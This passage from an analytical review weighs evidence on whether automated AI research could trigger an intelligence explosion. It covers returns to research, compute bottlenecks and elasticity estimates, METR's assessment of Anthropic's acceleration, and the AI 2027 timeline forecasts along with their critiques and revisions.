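The oldest objection is that ideas get harder to find. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support. One of its examples is Moore's law, which the semiconductor industry sustained between 1971 and 2014 only by investing far more labour and money. By one leading estimate, the industry's research productivity fell 18-fold over that period.

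This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. A doubling every two years for 43 years makes chips about 3 million times better. If 18 times the yearly effort was enough to sustain that, r was about log 3,000,000 / log 18, or roughly 5. This calculation overstates r because chip companies also needed ever more expensive factories, and software may behave differently. But the model already assumes that research gets harder, so a sceptic has to show that it gets harder faster than efficiency grows.

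Some newer evidence concerns AI directly. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. According to the blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they also estimated a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, which they take as a reason to think an intelligence explosion less likely.

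In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The calculation is meant to estimate how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. Naam thinks that full automation wouldn't remove the diminishing returns at each step.

The case draws on OpenAI's internal data, which show that its models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than their benchmark scores would suggest. It also draws on the steeply diminishing returns from larger training runs and longer thinking. Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to maintaining the pace of progress, which would mean some of AI's help only offsets the growing difficulty of the work. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September 2026.

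Naam (2026) recalls in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 60% more experiments. At that rate, each doubling of tokens brings about 7% more experiments. This is a good reason not to treat tokens as labour, as the count of 100 million researchers does. It is weaker evidence about r, because AI may also improve the choice and design of experiments, and because a shortage of chips would limit the number of experiments however good the AI was.

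A loop that only just sustains itself has r = 1, so Naam's result would correspond to an r of 0.1 to 0.2. Each doubling would then take at least 16 times as long as the last. Aschenbrenner's figures for growth in staff and efficiency, combined with the 100-fold growth in experiment compute, give values that low only if labour's weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula is between about 0.1 and 0.2. Greenblatt considers weights of 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. Naam's number would therefore be right only if human and AI thinking mattered very little compared with compute, or if AI's extra output were mostly worthless.

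METR's November assessment affects two of these inputs. It found an acceleration where Naam had seen none, without faster growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if extra labour adds almost nothing. It doesn't contradict the diminishing returns to training and thinking, or the evidence that AI needed help on short tasks. Naam called the calibration tentative and asked for better data. A feedback loop measured while people still do the hardest parts may also look weaker than a fully automated one, for the same reason that the last 10% of a job limits its overall speed. I would therefore not apply the factor of 5 to 10 to forecasts of what happens after full automation.

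Naam argued in an October article that running more copies of an agent solves many problems sooner, but that on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. A swarm of about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, so large swarms can solve some very hard problems. But nobody has published how far 100 agents would have got, a comparison that would test Naam's argument.

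Copies of one model may also produce ideas that are too similar, so a hundred million copies could all miss the same idea. In Jones's equation, this would mean a low λ. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that ideas become more homogeneous when everyone uses similar models, and notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures.

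Smith reports the opposite view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. Both fields reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring areas, and both let a model check its answers and practise thousands of times. The comparison works better for making code faster than for research in which a single test takes a month on a large cluster.

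### Extrapolating from the acceleration at Anthropic

Forecasters could now start from METR's result. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The reasoning is that better models will speed up researchers further, who will then build better models sooner.

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and its pace roughly doubled. Suppose this compounds, with the pace doubling again after every further two years' worth of progress. The next two years' worth would take a year, the two years' worth after that would take six months, then three months, and so on. Ten years' worth would take just under two years, compared with five years if the pace stayed at twice the old rate.

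This version is slower than Cotra's, but both assume that AI's help will keep growing faster than research gets harder. A single observed doubling of the pace can't establish that. As Cotra explains, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold the pace at twice the old rate, so uplift can rise without research accelerating further. Some of the extra AI labour also came from additional chips, whereas r describes what happens when the number of chips is fixed.

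Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion and gives no date for superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps and asks how much METR's findings should change one's view of each:

| Step in the loop | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour increases total research effort | Slightly stronger, but compute could still limit it later |
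| More research effort produces better models | A bit stronger |

The largest change concerns labour, because two years of model progress brought far more useful labour than Davidson had expected. The middle step changed least. A twofold acceleration is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without more compute, but not against the view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson finds the evidence for an intelligence explosion stronger than before but not overwhelming, and writes that it "could still go either way".

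Davidson also notes that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration can't easily dismiss the whole result, because they have to explain the acceleration in another way. If research produced more progress per unit of effort, that strengthens the last step of the loop. To avoid that conclusion, the sceptic has to show that some other input grew faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers compute for experiments a likely driver of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. If that is right, the faster progress depended partly on hardware, and a forecaster who extrapolates it learns little about a loop that runs on software alone.

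Tadepalli also objects to the end of the extrapolation. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, may also need data from other fields or skill at tasks whose results are hard to judge. Faster AI research would not necessarily supply either, so superintelligence could take longer than the model predicts even if r is well above 1.

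Anthropic's pace over the next year offers a partial test. In the compounding example, that pace reaches about four times the old rate by October 2027. If it is still near twice the old rate while AI does much more of the research, harder problems or scarce compute are offsetting the extra labour. Reaching four times the old rate would favour Cotra's extrapolation, provided that Anthropic also publishes how much its experiment compute grew.

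## Checking what scarce inputs would slow automated research

An AI company uses its chips to run its AI researchers, run the experiments they design, and train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the compute for each as a separate input, and any of these inputs can run short while the others are plentiful.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 100 chips for a week. Each researcher can then run one experiment a week. If a million automated researchers join them, the company can still run only 1,000 experiments a week, so each researcher can run one about every 19 years. The automated researchers can help only by making those experiments smaller, better chosen or unnecessary.

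For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. The interviewers concluded that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with 900 times the labour.

### How well labour can replace compute

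The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. With equal weights, 100 times the labour always makes software progress 10 times as fast on the same chips. Economists drop this assumption with a more general formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

S = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

S is again the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all relative to their starting values. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

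With compute fixed at K = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to S = 2/(1 + 1/L). S stays below 2 however large L becomes. For any σ below 1, the limit as L grows is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 8.3× | 14× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | 250,000× | No limit |

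Aschenbrenner's guess, a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in research effort, fits this formula with a σ of about 0.77. It also fits a power rule, with speed proportional to effort to the power of 1/6. Another thousandfold increase in effort would triple the speed under the power rule, but would add about 5% under the formula because progress would already be close to its limit.

The elasticity also affects whether progress can keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The conditions can be restated in terms of r, the returns to research, if r counts labour and compute together. When σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. When σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. When σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough, because research effort has a ceiling and each new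 idea takes more effort than the last. Progress could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, and in that case human researchers would eventually have caused an explosion without AI.

### What company data imply

Nobody has published an experiment that varies labour and compute at an AI company, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how companies responded to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If chips get ten times cheaper by this measure and a company responds by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If it uses a hundred times as much, σ is 2, and if it only uses twice as much, σ is 0.3.

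The estimates use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, drawn from headcounts, financial statements, job advertisements and chip rental prices. In the baseline version, the inputs are labour and raw compute, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34. That would make them excellent substitutes. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

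The answers are opposite because operations became far cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as models grew quickly. Companies used far more operations per employee, which looks like easy substitution. But they also spent a growing share of their money on near-frontier experiments when they could have hired more people, which looks like no substitution.

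Much of the second result follows from an assumption about research compute. Companies rarely disclose it, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for that reason. Once the regression includes training compute, prices can explain only differences in headcount, so the result is little evidence of how companies traded experiments against people.

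The baseline estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. Their description is reasonable in practice, because with equal weights the limit at 0.89 is more than 300-fold, and something else would probably stop the process first.

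A very low elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and raw compute is hard to reconcile with how much compute companies have bought. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a company has ten times its original staff. Increasing its compute from 100 to 1,000 times the original amount would speed up research by only 9%, so the company would have little reason to buy the chips. This argument doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because the number of those a company can run may not have grown at all.

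Anson Ho and Whitfill examined the middle case, Cobb-Douglas, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives compute a weight of 59%. Adjusting for research staff, payment in shares and other research spending raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on a weight of two-thirds for compute, so only a third of the returns to research remain when the number of chips is fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review, reports that their central estimates of r for three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. Dividing by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, too low for progress to accelerate. Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55 gives 0.7 to 1.0. The compute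 needed for experiments could therefore stop an explosion even without a hard ceiling.

### Getting more from the same chips

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson answered the objection that limited compute would slow automated research. He argued that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then both increase as the software improves, whereas the objection depends on the assumption that one of them is fixed.

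A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that a company always wants larger models. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments had been essential. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but researchers also had far more compute for small experiments every year during that period.

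How much a company can learn from small experiments depends on the idea being tested. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. Small experiments are less informative about the transformer, because its advantage over the older design grows with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, a company that tested only small models would have underestimated the transformer's value in 2023 by a factor of more than 40.

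Automated researchers could also choose experiments better, by designing more informative ones, stopping failing ones early and rejecting weak ideas before testing them. But if one experiment in ten currently produces something useful, perfect selection can raise the yield only tenfold. Selection also requires good judgement, and models did poorly when Baig, Joren and Benton tested their judgement in *TASTE*. More efficient code can speed up experiments too, but if an experiment uses 40% of a chip's full speed, perfect utilisation makes it only 2.5 times as fast. AI could also find ways to do the same experiment with fewer operations, which would raise that limit.

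Davidson adds that a company needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as improving scaffolding or using its models to produce better training data. In the production function, the scarcest input limits research, but a company can switch to whichever method best uses abundant labour. It is unknown whether any of these methods leads all the way to superintelligence.

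### Why factories may be a poor guide

Because there is so little evidence from AI, some forecasters have used elasticities estimated in other parts of the economy. An earlier Epoch AI article cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that an elasticity this low would end a software-only explosion before it had gained one order of magnitude. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 limits the speed-up to about fivefold. Davidson puts economists' estimates at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which implies limits from about twofold to 100-fold.

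Davidson's best argument against using these figures is that they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, 39% if it is 0.8 and 41% if it is 1, and small errors in factory data could hide those differences. But after a millionfold increase in labour, the predicted speed-ups for the same values of σ are 2, 14 and 1,000 times.

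Factory data also describe what happens when a company hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much the pace of progress would increase if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one instead of all having median ability. Their median estimate was a sixfold increase. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but factory data provide none on this question. Manufacturers also can't learn much from building miniature versions of their products, as AI researchers can from training small models.

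Over longer periods, economies behave more like Cobb-Douglas, perhaps because businesses invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could make that adjustment in days or weeks. This seems optimistic if finding new methods requires experiments.

Finally, Davidson thinks the limits implied by factory data are too low. If σ were 0.7, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only five times as fast, and Davidson considers any limit below tenfold implausible. Davidson bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers and accepts that a sceptic could reasonably defend a low limit.

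Davidson's preferred range for σ is about 0.83 to 1. Across that range, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress 6 to 10 times faster, so the exact value matters little at that scale. But a millionfold increase makes progress anywhere from 24 to 1,000 times faster. Davidson put the chance of gaining at least 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute in under a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%.

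### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each improves an algorithm. By the formula above, a team with ten times the compute should progress 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 2.7 times if it is 0.8, 3.2 times if it is 1 and 4.3 times if it is 2. Such a trial could fairly easily distinguish a σ of 0.5 from one of 2, but separating 0.8 from 1 would take many teams because researchers differ so much in skill and luck.

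Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how well algorithms found in small runs work in large ones. If most keep their advantage, automated researchers can do much of the search with little compute. Further experiments would separate gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms. Existing estimates come from published papers, none of which controlled both data and algorithms. If data explain most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, though AI could also filter data and generate new problems.

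These experiments are hard to run at the frontier, because testing an algorithm there takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies could run the trials, but they would have to deny chips to some expensive researchers and then publish results their competitors could use. A randomized trial with human researchers also wouldn't show how much compute an AI much cleverer than they are would need to do research.

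### Waiting for the next model

If engineers reduce the compute a model needs to run, the company can start more copies the same day. But a better training method doesn't make the automated researchers more capable until the company has used it to train a new model, which takes months. Eth and Davidson counted this delay among the obstacles to a software intelligence explosion.

The length of the delay depends on whether the company uses efficiency gains to shorten training runs or to train more capable models. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and each round of research doubles algorithmic efficiency. If the company only wants to match the previous model's capability, it can train the next model in 45 days, then 22, then 11, and all the runs together will take less than 180 days. If it wants each model to be as capable as possible, it will use the gains to increase effective compute,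 and every run will still take 90 days. It can then train only about four generations a year, however quickly its automated researchers come up with ideas.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model. In the earlier version, improvements took effect without retraining. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts.

Recent practice suggests that the delay may often be much shorter than 90 days. A cluster of a million H100 equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days and one of 2×10^27 in about two months. Developers can also improve a model through post-training without repeating the pretraining, as OpenAI did from o1 to GPT-5. But while a company trains on its whole cluster, it has no chips left for experiments or for running the automated researchers, so shortening the delay this way reduces the research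 it can do in the meantime.

### The work that AI does not speed up

People may also remain necessary for part of the job. If a share h of the original work continues at its old speed and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of work not sped up | AI does the rest 10× as fast | 100× as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
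| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

If a tenth of the work is not sped up, a ten-week project will still take at least a week. Once AI is very fast, a forecaster should pay more attention to the work that is not sped up than to further gains in speed. That work includes waiting as well as human labour, so a project that depends on a month-long experiment will take at least a month, even if people do none of the work.

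The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the remaining tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both lets the same compute produce more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper assumes that each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human-only share by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 0.5, a hundredfold improvement cuts the share from 10% to 1%, and the limit in the table rises from 10 to 100. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* likewise concludes from indirect evidence that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

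Companies can also choose to automate a task before AI does it well. If a model's choice of experiment is somewhat worse than a senior researcher's but is ready a week earlier, a company racing its competitors may accept it. The shortage of senior researchers then lowers the quality of the research instead of slowing it. Companies have good reason to keep people involved for longer in expensive experiments, where a bad choice wastes a month on a large cluster.

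### No clear bottleneck at Anthropic

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (July 2026) listed several shortages that could make an acceleration slow down and stop, including shortages of data, experiments, and compute for training or running models. It did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In its assessment of Anthropic that autumn, METR likewise found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

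This finding applies to a company that can buy more chips or move them from other uses, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to continue on a fixed number of chips. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had strong incentives to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in Greenblatt's formula, which lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to about 44%.

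The same reasoning lowers the labour uplift needed to explain METR's result. Cotra's method requires an uplift of 6.3 to make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast on unchanged compute. If research compute also grew 2.5-fold beyond its earlier trend, an uplift of 2.5 would be enough, which is what Kwa estimated from Anthropic's code output. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that the cost per chip doesn't rise as a company uses more compute. That is probably false, and if the cost does rise, AI would account for more of the speedup.

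Anthropic has not published how much its research compute grew, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration would have happened without that growth. They also can't see how long its researchers wait for chips or how often small experiments predict the results of large ones. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle these questions. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

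## Putting dates on automated research and superintelligence

To turn these estimates into a date, a forecaster has to choose a milestone, then estimate how far AI is from reaching it and how fast AI will progress. The *AI 2027* team explained its forecasts in two supplements, one on when AI will first be able to take over a company's coding and the other on when AI will reach the milestones between that point and superintelligence.

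### Dating a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses a demanding definition of a superhuman coder. A company with one could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The coder has to carry out experiments but doesn't have to choose them.

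Their first method extends METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. In March 2025 the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months. Lifland thought it would need six months on real work, and raised this to 10 years to account for the gap between METR's timed tasks and the work of top engineers. A year here means 2,000 working hours.

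They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, but disagreed slightly about whether it would stay there. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth that slows down. With the central figures, the two main cases give these dates:

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
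|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months, to December 2028 | 29 months, to August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months, to April 2031 | 37 months, to April 2028 |

They then added about four months for making the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. Their simulation drew most of these quantities from wide distributions and let AI speed up its own development. Partly for that reason, Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than either date in the bottom row.

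The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that people can work on for up to eight hours. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. They also asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for its estimates.

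| Remaining gap | Lifland's median, in months | FutureSearch's median, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |
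| Simple total | 42.5 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected long tasks to be easier than Lifland did and everything else to be harder. It estimated that the largest gap would be the lack of feedback. On RE-Bench, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. METR later found that models do much better on checkable tasks than on those needing judgement, which supports FutureSearch on this point.

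AI would close the later gaps faster than the early ones because it would already be speeding up research. The team intended this speed-up to grow slowly at first, but a bug made it grow too quickly. In the team's example, AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. The factor halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug, which the team disclosed in December 2025, had moved the median about nine months too early.

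Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, which he did not simply take from either method. Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. FutureSearch had added about a year to its modelled date, and *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives the main reasons, which are that governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and companies might run into trouble or put other products first. The scenario has the coder arriving in March 2027, earlier than all three medians. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted to play events all the way through because few others had. Such a story has to give each event a single date, even when the forecast behind it runs from 2026 to after 2050.

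### From the coder to superintelligence

The takeoff model estimates how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help, then divides that time by the speed-up from AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and makes algorithmic progress 5 times as fast. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. The team gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be an SAR. Otherwise, they estimated that people alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an SAR.

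At a constant 5 times the speed, four years of work would take nearly ten months. But the speed-up rises to 25 by the time the SAR arrives, and if it rises smoothly, the work takes just under five months. That puts the SAR's arrival in late July, in line with the team's median of July 2027. The scenario itself uses August.

The next step is an AI vastly better at research than the best human. The team's central estimate was that people alone would need 19 years to take this step. At 25 times the speed, it would take about nine months, or less if the speed-up keeps growing. The 80% interval for the human-only time is 2.3 to 380 years, which becomes about a month to 15 years at 25 times the speed.

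*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the speed-up factors because, under Amdahl's law, the work that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain. A 25-fold speed-up requires that no more than 4% of the original work continue at its old pace, and nothing measured so far comes close to testing that factor. The factor of 5 is much easier to defend because it allows up to 20%. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress at Anthropic had already become 2 to 3 times as fast by October 2026, which makes a factor of 5 look reasonable for a much stronger coder.

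### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the timelines model is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous blogger. titotal objected mainly to the superexponential curve, arguing that it had little justification, fitted past data poorly and largely determined the model's forecast.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

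4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The curve passes both ten years and a thousand years before then, so a superhuman coder arrives by that date whichever horizon it needs. The forecast also depends little on the measured ability it extrapolates from. If the best model of March 2025 had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, a 60-fold difference, the coder would arrive less than four months later on the superexponential curve, compared with more than two years later under steady doubling.

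Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for the curve. METR's doubling time had shortened since 2024, though the evidence came from few data points. They also thought that someone who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. The second argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the shortening is 10%, or that it had begun by March 2025.

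Lifland had already revised the model in May, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. In the new version, the chance of superexponential growth starts lower and rises as horizons get longer. Lifland argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lower that chance too. This addresses the example above but requires one more judgement. The largest correction changed how the model handles diminishing returns to research, and it added 13 months to the time-horizon method's estimate.

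| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 |

titotal had seen the revised model and thought that most of the objections still applied to it. The team then conceded several more. A graph it had posted on social media didn't represent a typical run of the model, one of its arguments for superexponential growth was wrong, and it might do better to drop RE-Bench from the second method altogether. It still considered the model the least bad one available.

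The remaining disagreement was about what a model is for. titotal wanted either a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before anyone acted on the output. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal asked for too close a match in several places. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique but still defends using imperfect models. Its writer had independently set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when running the code. This model is probably best used to test how much the forecast date depends on each assumption. If changing one assumption moves the date by three years, the original date is too uncertain to quote.

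Later data allow a rough check of the curve. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, steady doubling every 4.5 months predicts 22-fold growth in the horizon, and the superexponential curve predicts 48-fold. METR's 50% horizon grew about 27-fold. That is closer to steady doubling, but METR changed its tasks during that period, and the two predictions differ by about a factor of two, which is roughly the error in a single horizon estimate.

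### Revisions in both directions

In December 2025 the team replaced the model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point was much lower.

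The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons, most of which concern the time horizon. METR had revised its tasks, new models had continued the fast trend since 2024, and both main forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. The fourth reason was Kokotajlo's impression that Claude Opus 4.6 was very capable, which led him to cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

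| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for the intelligence explosion | 2030, for a superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029, for the AC | Early 2032, for the AC |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2028, for the AC | Mid-2030, for the AC |
| November 2026 | 2027, for the SAR | 2027, for the SAR |

The revisions in the first three rows are reasonable, though they may look indecisive. Lifland's original 80% interval for the coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so a two-year shift is comparatively small. Revisions should also go both ways, because a forecaster who could foresee the direction of the next one should already have changed the forecast. The last row shows a larger shift. Because the SAR is a later milestone than the AC, Lifland's dates must have moved by more than three years in a few months.

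As a second check, the team compared events with the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff would start 32 months after publication and run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, the pace had risen to 75% of the predicted one.

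The result of this method depends on which measures the team averages. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% on the same evidence. The measure most relevant to the forecast, AI's help to researchers, stood at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Data-centre construction and benchmark scores were much closer to the scenario's predictions.

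By August the team no longer trusted the time horizon as its main guide, since nobody could say which horizon corresponds to an AC. It preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would need an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in the spring of 2028. The target uplift is easier to define than a target time horizon, but the current uplift, which is the subject of the disputes over Anthropic's staff polls, is much harder to measure.

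### The forecast of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expected the SAR in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

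They compared several methods:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
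| The team's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's result | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and interpreting them. The first method assumes no further acceleration from automation, so its early date comes entirely from recent progress being faster than the historical rate. The full model's date is even earlier because it includes further acceleration and because the runs that match METR's result usually start with better taste. In the median run, the AI of September 2026 already has the taste of a median human researcher. When the team also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later.

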